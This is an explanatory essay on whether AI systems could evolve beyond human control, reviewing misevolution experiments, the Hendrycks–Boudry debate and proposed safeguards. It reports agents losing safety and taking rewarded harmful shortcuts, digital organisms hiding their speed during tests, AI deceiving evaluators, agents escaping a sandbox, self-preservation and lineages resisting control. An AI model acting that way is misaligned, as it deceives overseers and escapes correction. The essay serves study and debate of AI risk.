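Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied this with agents that changed their own memory, tools or workflow. They call unintended harmful change during self-improvement "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and saved strategies from its earlier attempts. In another, a search program revised an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming problems. Neither process rewarded or penalised refusals of harmful requests. The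 researchers measured how the agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after the changes, and again after adding a corrective instruction:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
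| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them, favouring more detailed ones. This helped with ordinary programming, but a more detailed answer to a harmful request is often more harmful. Only the workflow experiment involved selection among competing versions. The memory experiment followed a single agent that changed its own notes, so it is evidence about inherited side effects, not natural selection.

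Some of the other failures that Shao and colleagues report occurred for a different reason: the score did not measure what people wanted. They gave seven models invented records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which harmful shortcuts had earned good ratings. Leading models took such shortcuts in over 60% of 40 cases when given the records, but never took them without the records. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with success and behaved far less safely.

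For tools, the researchers designed 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a chance to build a tool. Reusing that tool in the second task could create a security risk. Eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, with rates from 56% to 76%. The researchers built each pair around a known weakness, so these figures don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

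### Later tests of misevolution

In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. In the customer service cases, the memories raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0–10% to 90–100% for ten of the models. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at zero in all four fields. But it reused tools unsafely in 40% of the tool tests, where the models ranged from 24% to 56%.

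The same report shows that self-modification doesn't always make agents less safe. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook and could rewrite their own personality files. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four models did at least slightly better than before, and the weakest fell for 10 of the attacks instead of 16. Many popular Moltbook posts discussed security, so the agents may have learned caution from them.

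*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the cause. The researchers let agents based on seven models build up memories of harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. Every model complied with harmful tasks more often on all three benchmarks. On one test of web-browsing agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 17% to 23%, so the resistance it showed in the February tests does not extend to every test.

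In a follow-up on the same web test, GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful requests without memories and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it complied with only 38%, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the increase. The memories mainly described how to complete tasks, which made agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse some harmless requests.

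*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that letting agents develop their own skills made them more useful in 15 of 21 settings but also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. When an agent saves a successful procedure, it may save an unsafe step along with the useful ones.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying agents with otherwise identical agents that could not change themselves. In the final tests, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety checks and the others failed none. However, the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agents would pass and the changed ones would fail. Across all 3,435 tests that the search tried, the failure rates were 32% for the self-modifying agents and 24% for the others. This smaller gap is a better guide to the size of the effect, but these tests also came from a search for failures, so they don't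 show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### Resistance to incomplete control

Incomplete control of a reproducing population can favour the individuals that resist it, as happens with antibiotics and pesticides. Suppose ten bacteria in a million are resistant to a drug, and each dose kills 99.9% of the others. The first dose leaves about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and the ten resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.001% to 1%. If the survivors multiply into the space left by the dead bacteria until there are a million again, a second dose leaves about 990 ordinary bacteria and 9,900 resistant ones, a resistant share of 91%.

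Müller and colleagues expect the same of evolving AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their argument: unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it. For the comparison to apply to AI, three things must be true:

- The systems differ in how well they survive the control.
- Their descendants inherit those differences.
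- The survivors go on to reproduce, whether they copy themselves or people copy them.

Ofria's organisms met all three conditions, which makes them the closest digital parallel to antibiotic resistance. Exact copies of a language model do not meet the first two, because their weights are identical. An agent that changes only its own memory does not meet the third unless something copies the agent or its notes.

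AI developers could meet the conditions without any self-copying system, by repeatedly building new models from those that pass an imperfect safety test. But if they discover the test's flaw and still control all the copies, they can use lineage records to find and discard the affected descendants, whereas a doctor cannot recall the descendants of a resistant bacterium.

Animal breeding is a more reassuring precedent because thousands of years of selection have made domesticated species easier to control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders selected traits that did not weaken human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help systems deceive people or escape. They also point out that manipulation doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts.

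## The dispute over whether AI evolution is becoming dangerous

All sides think that AI systems which reproduced, varied and competed without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how close AI development is to that point, and about whether competition between companies could have similar results while people still choose which systems to keep.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and favour selfish AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in 2025 that when people choose which systems to keep, they are domesticating AI, and that domestication often produces the opposite of selfishness. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took a position between the two. They accepted that people still act as breeders but thought current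 trends could soon lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thought this prediction exaggerated, as he wrote in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. PNAS published a condensed version of his essay as a comment in July, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied.

### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here means that an agent's behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better. Other companies will then copy it or lose business.

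But extra options help only if using them usually goes unpunished. If breaking a rule earns a company 10 and getting caught costs it 100, breaking the rule is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Boudry and Friederich's historical examples fit this reasoning. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode standards.

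These examples show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, partly for reasons that Boudry and Friederich themselves give. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but the makers of a general AI system do not fully understand how it works, and it could do harm in a great many ways. Customers may also never discover that an AI agent misled them, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide.

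In an appendix, Hendrycks argues that human selection doesn't solve the problem. Developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business, which may differ from what they would choose freely, so we learn little from calling their choices "artificial selection". Boudry and Friederich think the meaning of "selection" shifts here. Lewontin's conditions cover both natural and artificial selection, but the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, whereas dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding.

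Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not predict selfishness. But Hendrycks's point about constrained choice still holds, because a company racing to match a rival's release has less freedom to choose than a dog breeder does.

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of words such as "selfish" and "control". Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if the AI has no concept of a human. Müller and colleagues, in a passage that Boudry quotes, ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that one might as well accuse poodle genes of manipulating people who like fluffy dogs. If a company breeds a chatbot to be addictive, the company's pursuit of profit is enough to explain the harm.

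### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualify easily, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations. Müller and colleagues point to the self-copying tests, which show that one barrier to an ecosystem scenario has weakened, though heritable variation is still missing.

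Hendrycks raises a different problem, which doesn't require self-copying. If a company has one agent that is easy to switch off and another so closely tied to its daily work that switching it off would be very disruptive, the company will more often keep the second. Its managers still have formal control, but their choices favour systems that are hard to remove. Hendrycks compares this to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

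Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems which escaped human control might plan their own evolution instead of evolving blindly. Such a population would be less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense, but no easier to stop. Control over reproduction therefore matters more for safety than how closely the process resembles natural selection.

### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. A company may select for obedience, but a social platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those best at attacking computers.

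Boudry compares this to the way most domestication happened. Many farmers produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without meaning to. Boudry thinks that so many different preferences make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

However, preferences that most users share do not cancel out. If 100 companies are choosing between versions of an agent, and half want a formal style and half a chatty one, neither style will take over. But if 80 of them want an agent that asks for permission less often, that trait will spread, even though none of them set out to weaken oversight. Dog breeders disagreed about size and coat, but nearly all wanted a dog that would not bite its owner. AI users probably want obedient agents, which supports Boudry's argument, but also agents that get work done with little supervision.

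Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from blind selection, since copying would stop if they all stopped. But a single breeder can end a dangerous line by refusing to breed from it, while thousands of people with their own copies of a model would all have to refuse. Selection by many people can therefore lack the control that makes breeding reassuring, even if a person approves every copy.

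### Selecting for intelligence

Müller and colleagues object that selecting for cognitive ability, unlike breeding for milk or fur, weakens control. Boudry responds that developers have been making chess programs stronger for decades, and that these programs now far outplay grandmasters but have not become harder to control.

This is good evidence that skill does not by itself bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about the means of escape, which worry Müller and colleagues. A chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot persuade its operator or copy its own files however well it plays. Boudry and Friederich themselves call the goals of chess programs narrow, and they expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation because such systems will be more powerful.

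Dogs are a better comparison because breeders wanted them both to learn difficult work and to obey. AI developers can likewise select for both ability and obedience. Control declines only if each gain in ability reduces it by more than developers can restore. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, point to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An agent that checks with its user before every command is easier to control but slower.

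Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on alignment tests because companies compete on safety as well as ability. The higher scores are encouraging, but they would also rise if models were getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

Breeders can also produce dangerous animals on purpose. Boudry and Friederich write that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They mention the American Bully XL, a dog that can seriously injure its owner, and note that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal while keeping full control of their reproduction.

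An escaped AI might keep some of its tameness. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them. But tameness that did not help a program spread might decay, as unrewarded content did in Hintze's replicators.

### Whether AI systems have anything to gain

Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that selection acts differently on AI systems than on organisms. In nature, a whole organism either reproduces or does not, so all its abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training adjusts weights to reduce errors on tasks, and researchers choose architectures and data based on their results, but neither process rewards a system for its own persistence. Many products also combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, so there is no lasting individual that could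 preserve itself.

Some researchers expect self-preservation anyway, because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve any goal. Drexler replies that this argument applies only to systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, and that even very capable systems can simply respond to requests.

The argument fits gradient descent well but the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because that system's surrounding program selects whole agents, and an agent that can no longer edit code has no offspring. Drexler also concedes that economic pressures could lead to self-preserving behaviour. The essay is therefore best read as a claim about what current training produces by default.

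In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry applies similar reasoning to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring if it fools predators, whereas a language model gains nothing from a lie. On this view, the model only imitates deceptive people in its training data, just as it can imitate someone in love. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training.

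Müller and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. A deceived evaluator may approve a dangerous system, however the system came to deceive. If developers build on the systems that evaluators approve, deception also gives a system more descendants, as in Harris's model. Boudry answers that companies retrain models that deceive, which makes deception a disadvantage, but this applies only to deception that the companies detect.

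Boudry also writes that AI systems do nothing until somebody asks them to. A reader objected that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. People had given those agents their task, so the incident is weak evidence that they had drives of their own. But it does show that agents can escape confinement without having evolved such drives.

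Drexler worries instead that selecting systems for how well they please people could produce ones that give users what they seem to want while weakening their judgement, as social media feeds that maximise engagement already do.

### Inherited learning and borrowed parts

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues expect AI evolution to speed up through the inheritance of acquired traits, the inheritance of weights, and adapters and merges that recombine useful changes. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares borrowed code to the antibiotic resistance genes that bacteria pick up from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which function it needs and then find the code for it.

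Borrowing traits from other lineages can save many generations. Suppose a new trait doubles the number of offspring and starts in one of 1,000 lineages. If the trait passes only from parent to offspring, it takes about ten generations to reach half the population. If its developer publishes it, every other lineage can adopt it in the next generation.

Boudry and Friederich draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that natural selection "loses traction" once sharing has mixed the lines of descent, because a trait's success no longer depends on the success of one lineage. The two claims are compatible, since borrowing makes AI change both faster and less Darwinian. For people concerned about safety, the speed matters more, because they have to keep up with the change whatever its cause.

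How fast AI lineages can change in practice is less clear. Hendrycks imagines systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to produce 80 agents. Testing whether an edit helped can take hours, even though editing a file takes almost no time. Borrowing is also limited because ordinary merges need a common base model and most copied skills do not receive later improvements.

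### Testing by behaviour

Müller and colleagues expect that tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge the systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it. Such tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If it then carries out 100 million tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times.

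Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a failure depends on a cue that never occurs in testing, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it.

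Boudry accepts that behavioural testing carries some risk but replies that it is nothing new, because dog breeders selected animals for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry and Friederich's earlier paper, however, includes the example of potato breeders who sometimes produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene. A breeder's mistake also starts in one litter or one field, whereas a company can send the same faulty weights to millions of users at once. Developers have one advantage over those breeders because they can examine a model's weights and have begun to interpret parts of them. Until they can do this reliably, behavioural tests will miss some rare failures.

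### Whether control must be complete

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", so that AI cannot evolve resistance to it. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate but expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses have never infected every machine, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AI systems could help hunt down feral ones.

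Simple arithmetic helps separate the two claims. Let R be the average number of copies an escaped program makes before someone removes it. If R is below 1, the program's line eventually dies out, so control can succeed without being perfect. The line produces an average of R/(1 − R) copies before it dies out, which is one copy if R is 0.5 and nine if R is 0.9.

If one copy in 1,000 has a heritable change that lets it evade removal, the chance that such a variant ever appears is about 0.1% per escape when R is 0.5 and 0.9% when R is 0.9. After 1,000 separate escapes, the chance for R = 0.5 rises to about 63%. A variant's line might still die out by luck. Imperfect control can thus work for a long time if escapes are rare and removal is quick, but it becomes less reliable as escapes accumulate.

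Boudry's point about parasites is reassuring only while AI depends on people. A parasite that kills most of its hosts limits its own spread by running out of places to live. Feral AI would likewise need people to maintain computers and power stations, but only until machines could do that work. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large mammals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain under control.

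### Harm without human-level intelligence

None of these dangers requires a system as intelligent as a person. Fairly small models have copied themselves, and Avida's tiny programs evolved to slow down during tests, which hid their real speed. When many people select a harmful trait, they supply the intelligence. Borrowing an adapter only requires copying a file, and simple software can have rare, disastrous faults. Even the argument about selecting for intelligence applies to a system with only one dangerous skill, such as finding security holes.

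*Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm because of their physical strength, and that large numbers of them might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

Müller and colleagues use rabies as an example. *The (Re-)Emergence and Spread of Viral Zoonotic Disease* explains that the virus manipulates its hosts by infecting parts of the brain and making them aggressive, so they bite other animals. It also causes throat spasms when they drink, and avoiding water may increase the amount of virus in their saliva.

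The history of rabies also shows how much an already evolved replicator can gain from new opportunities to spread. *Large-Scale Phylogenomic Analysis Reveals the Complex Evolutionary History of Rabies Virus* compared 321 genomes and concluded that dog rabies probably spread around the world as trade between continents grew from the 15th century. The paper found no clear evidence that the virus had to adapt before jumping from dogs to other carnivores, although some changes accompanied its spread in Asian ferret-badgers.

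But the virus was already good at infecting mammals after long selection in the wild, and no AI system has a comparable history. The example proves that manipulation does not require intelligence, but it does not show that AI is likely to evolve manipulative behavior soon. Language models may not need to evolve it, since they learn from human writing how to persuade people.

### The "Wuhan moment" and precaution

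In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that Boudry had misread their point, which was that people had known every conceivable route to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have restricted those routes with stricter regulation.

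Boudry doubts this as well. Many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. The "Wuhan moment" is a poor comparison of evolutionary histories. It makes sense as a warning about neglected precautions, though the phrase "all conceivable routes" is too strong. If nobody can list every route by which AI might escape, that is a reason for rules aimed at self-replication in general.

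Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible harm. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that when society could collapse, people should base their actions on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

Boudry objects that bans also harm people. Opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID caused far more often. Boudry acknowledges that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower version of it for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

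Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. The rule about worst outcomes has no such limit and could justify almost any restriction. Comparing particular measures is more useful. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would have few drawbacks because hardly anyone needs such agents. A ban on fine-tuning and merging would stop a lot of useful work.

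### Major transitions and joint human-AI evolution

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used the term "major transitions" for changes such as the shift from single cells to multicellular bodies, after which the cells reproduce as parts of a whole. Brooks counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues see similar trends in AI, including growing complexity and agents that work in teams. Brooks replies that these trends also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

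A separate proposal is that humans and AI could evolve together as one unit. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that their growing interdependence might lead selection to act on them as a whole. The combination would also have to reproduce and pass on its differences. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* proposes that parents could have the contents of their AI devices copied to their children's devices. Selection could then act on the combinations of person and AI if some led to more children than others. Children do not normally inherit their parents' AI assistants, so this remains speculation.

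The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a scenario in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. It quotes Michael Hochberg, who thinks this change would not necessarily be threatening, although many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

### Proposed safeguards

Müller and colleagues' main proposal is central human control of AI reproduction. Rana and Singh want regulators to decide when such controls apply by checking whether an agent, together with the software around it, has five properties:

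1. **Replication:** it can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. **Inheritance:** its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
3. **Variation:** it can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools.
4. **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, users, markets or the need to avoid removal favour some versions.
5. **Access:** it can use browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's systems.

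They cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run and can also update its model. Many ordinary coding agents would have most of the five properties, so the list needs cut-offs.

Rana and Singh propose conditions for releasing AI agents. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would run in sandboxes. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, an independent system would log risky actions, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. A numerical threshold might limit the average number of copies an agent starts without a person's approval.

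Hendrycks proposes changing what selection favors by shaping AI agents' motivations, limiting their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Experience in aviation suggests that this can work if failures are easy to detect and expensive for those responsible.

| Safeguard | Main weakness | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of reproduction | Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded | Companies control copies of models they keep private |
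| Lineage records for prompts, adapters and merges | Developers can omit or falsify them | Voluntary and incomplete |
| Changed selection pressures | Evaluators must be able to detect the harmful trait | Partial, through safety training and customers' choices |
| Rana and Singh's release conditions | Few numerical limits | Some developers use sandboxes and logs, but the full set is a proposal |
| Ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Hard to enforce against people acting in secret | A proposal that both sides support |

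These measures work best together. Lineage records would help developers find the descendants of a faulty model, but only central control or revocable signatures would let them stop those descendants from running. None of these would do much about a model that someone had copied and stripped of its signature. Limiting computing power and detecting unauthorised copies would matter more in that case.

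No law appears to require any of the safeguards aimed specifically at evolution. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is law, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Rana and Singh consider such rules necessary but point out that the rules focus on matters such as intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. A developer could check all of these for a single agent without asking whether the agent's modified copies had begun to form a lineage.
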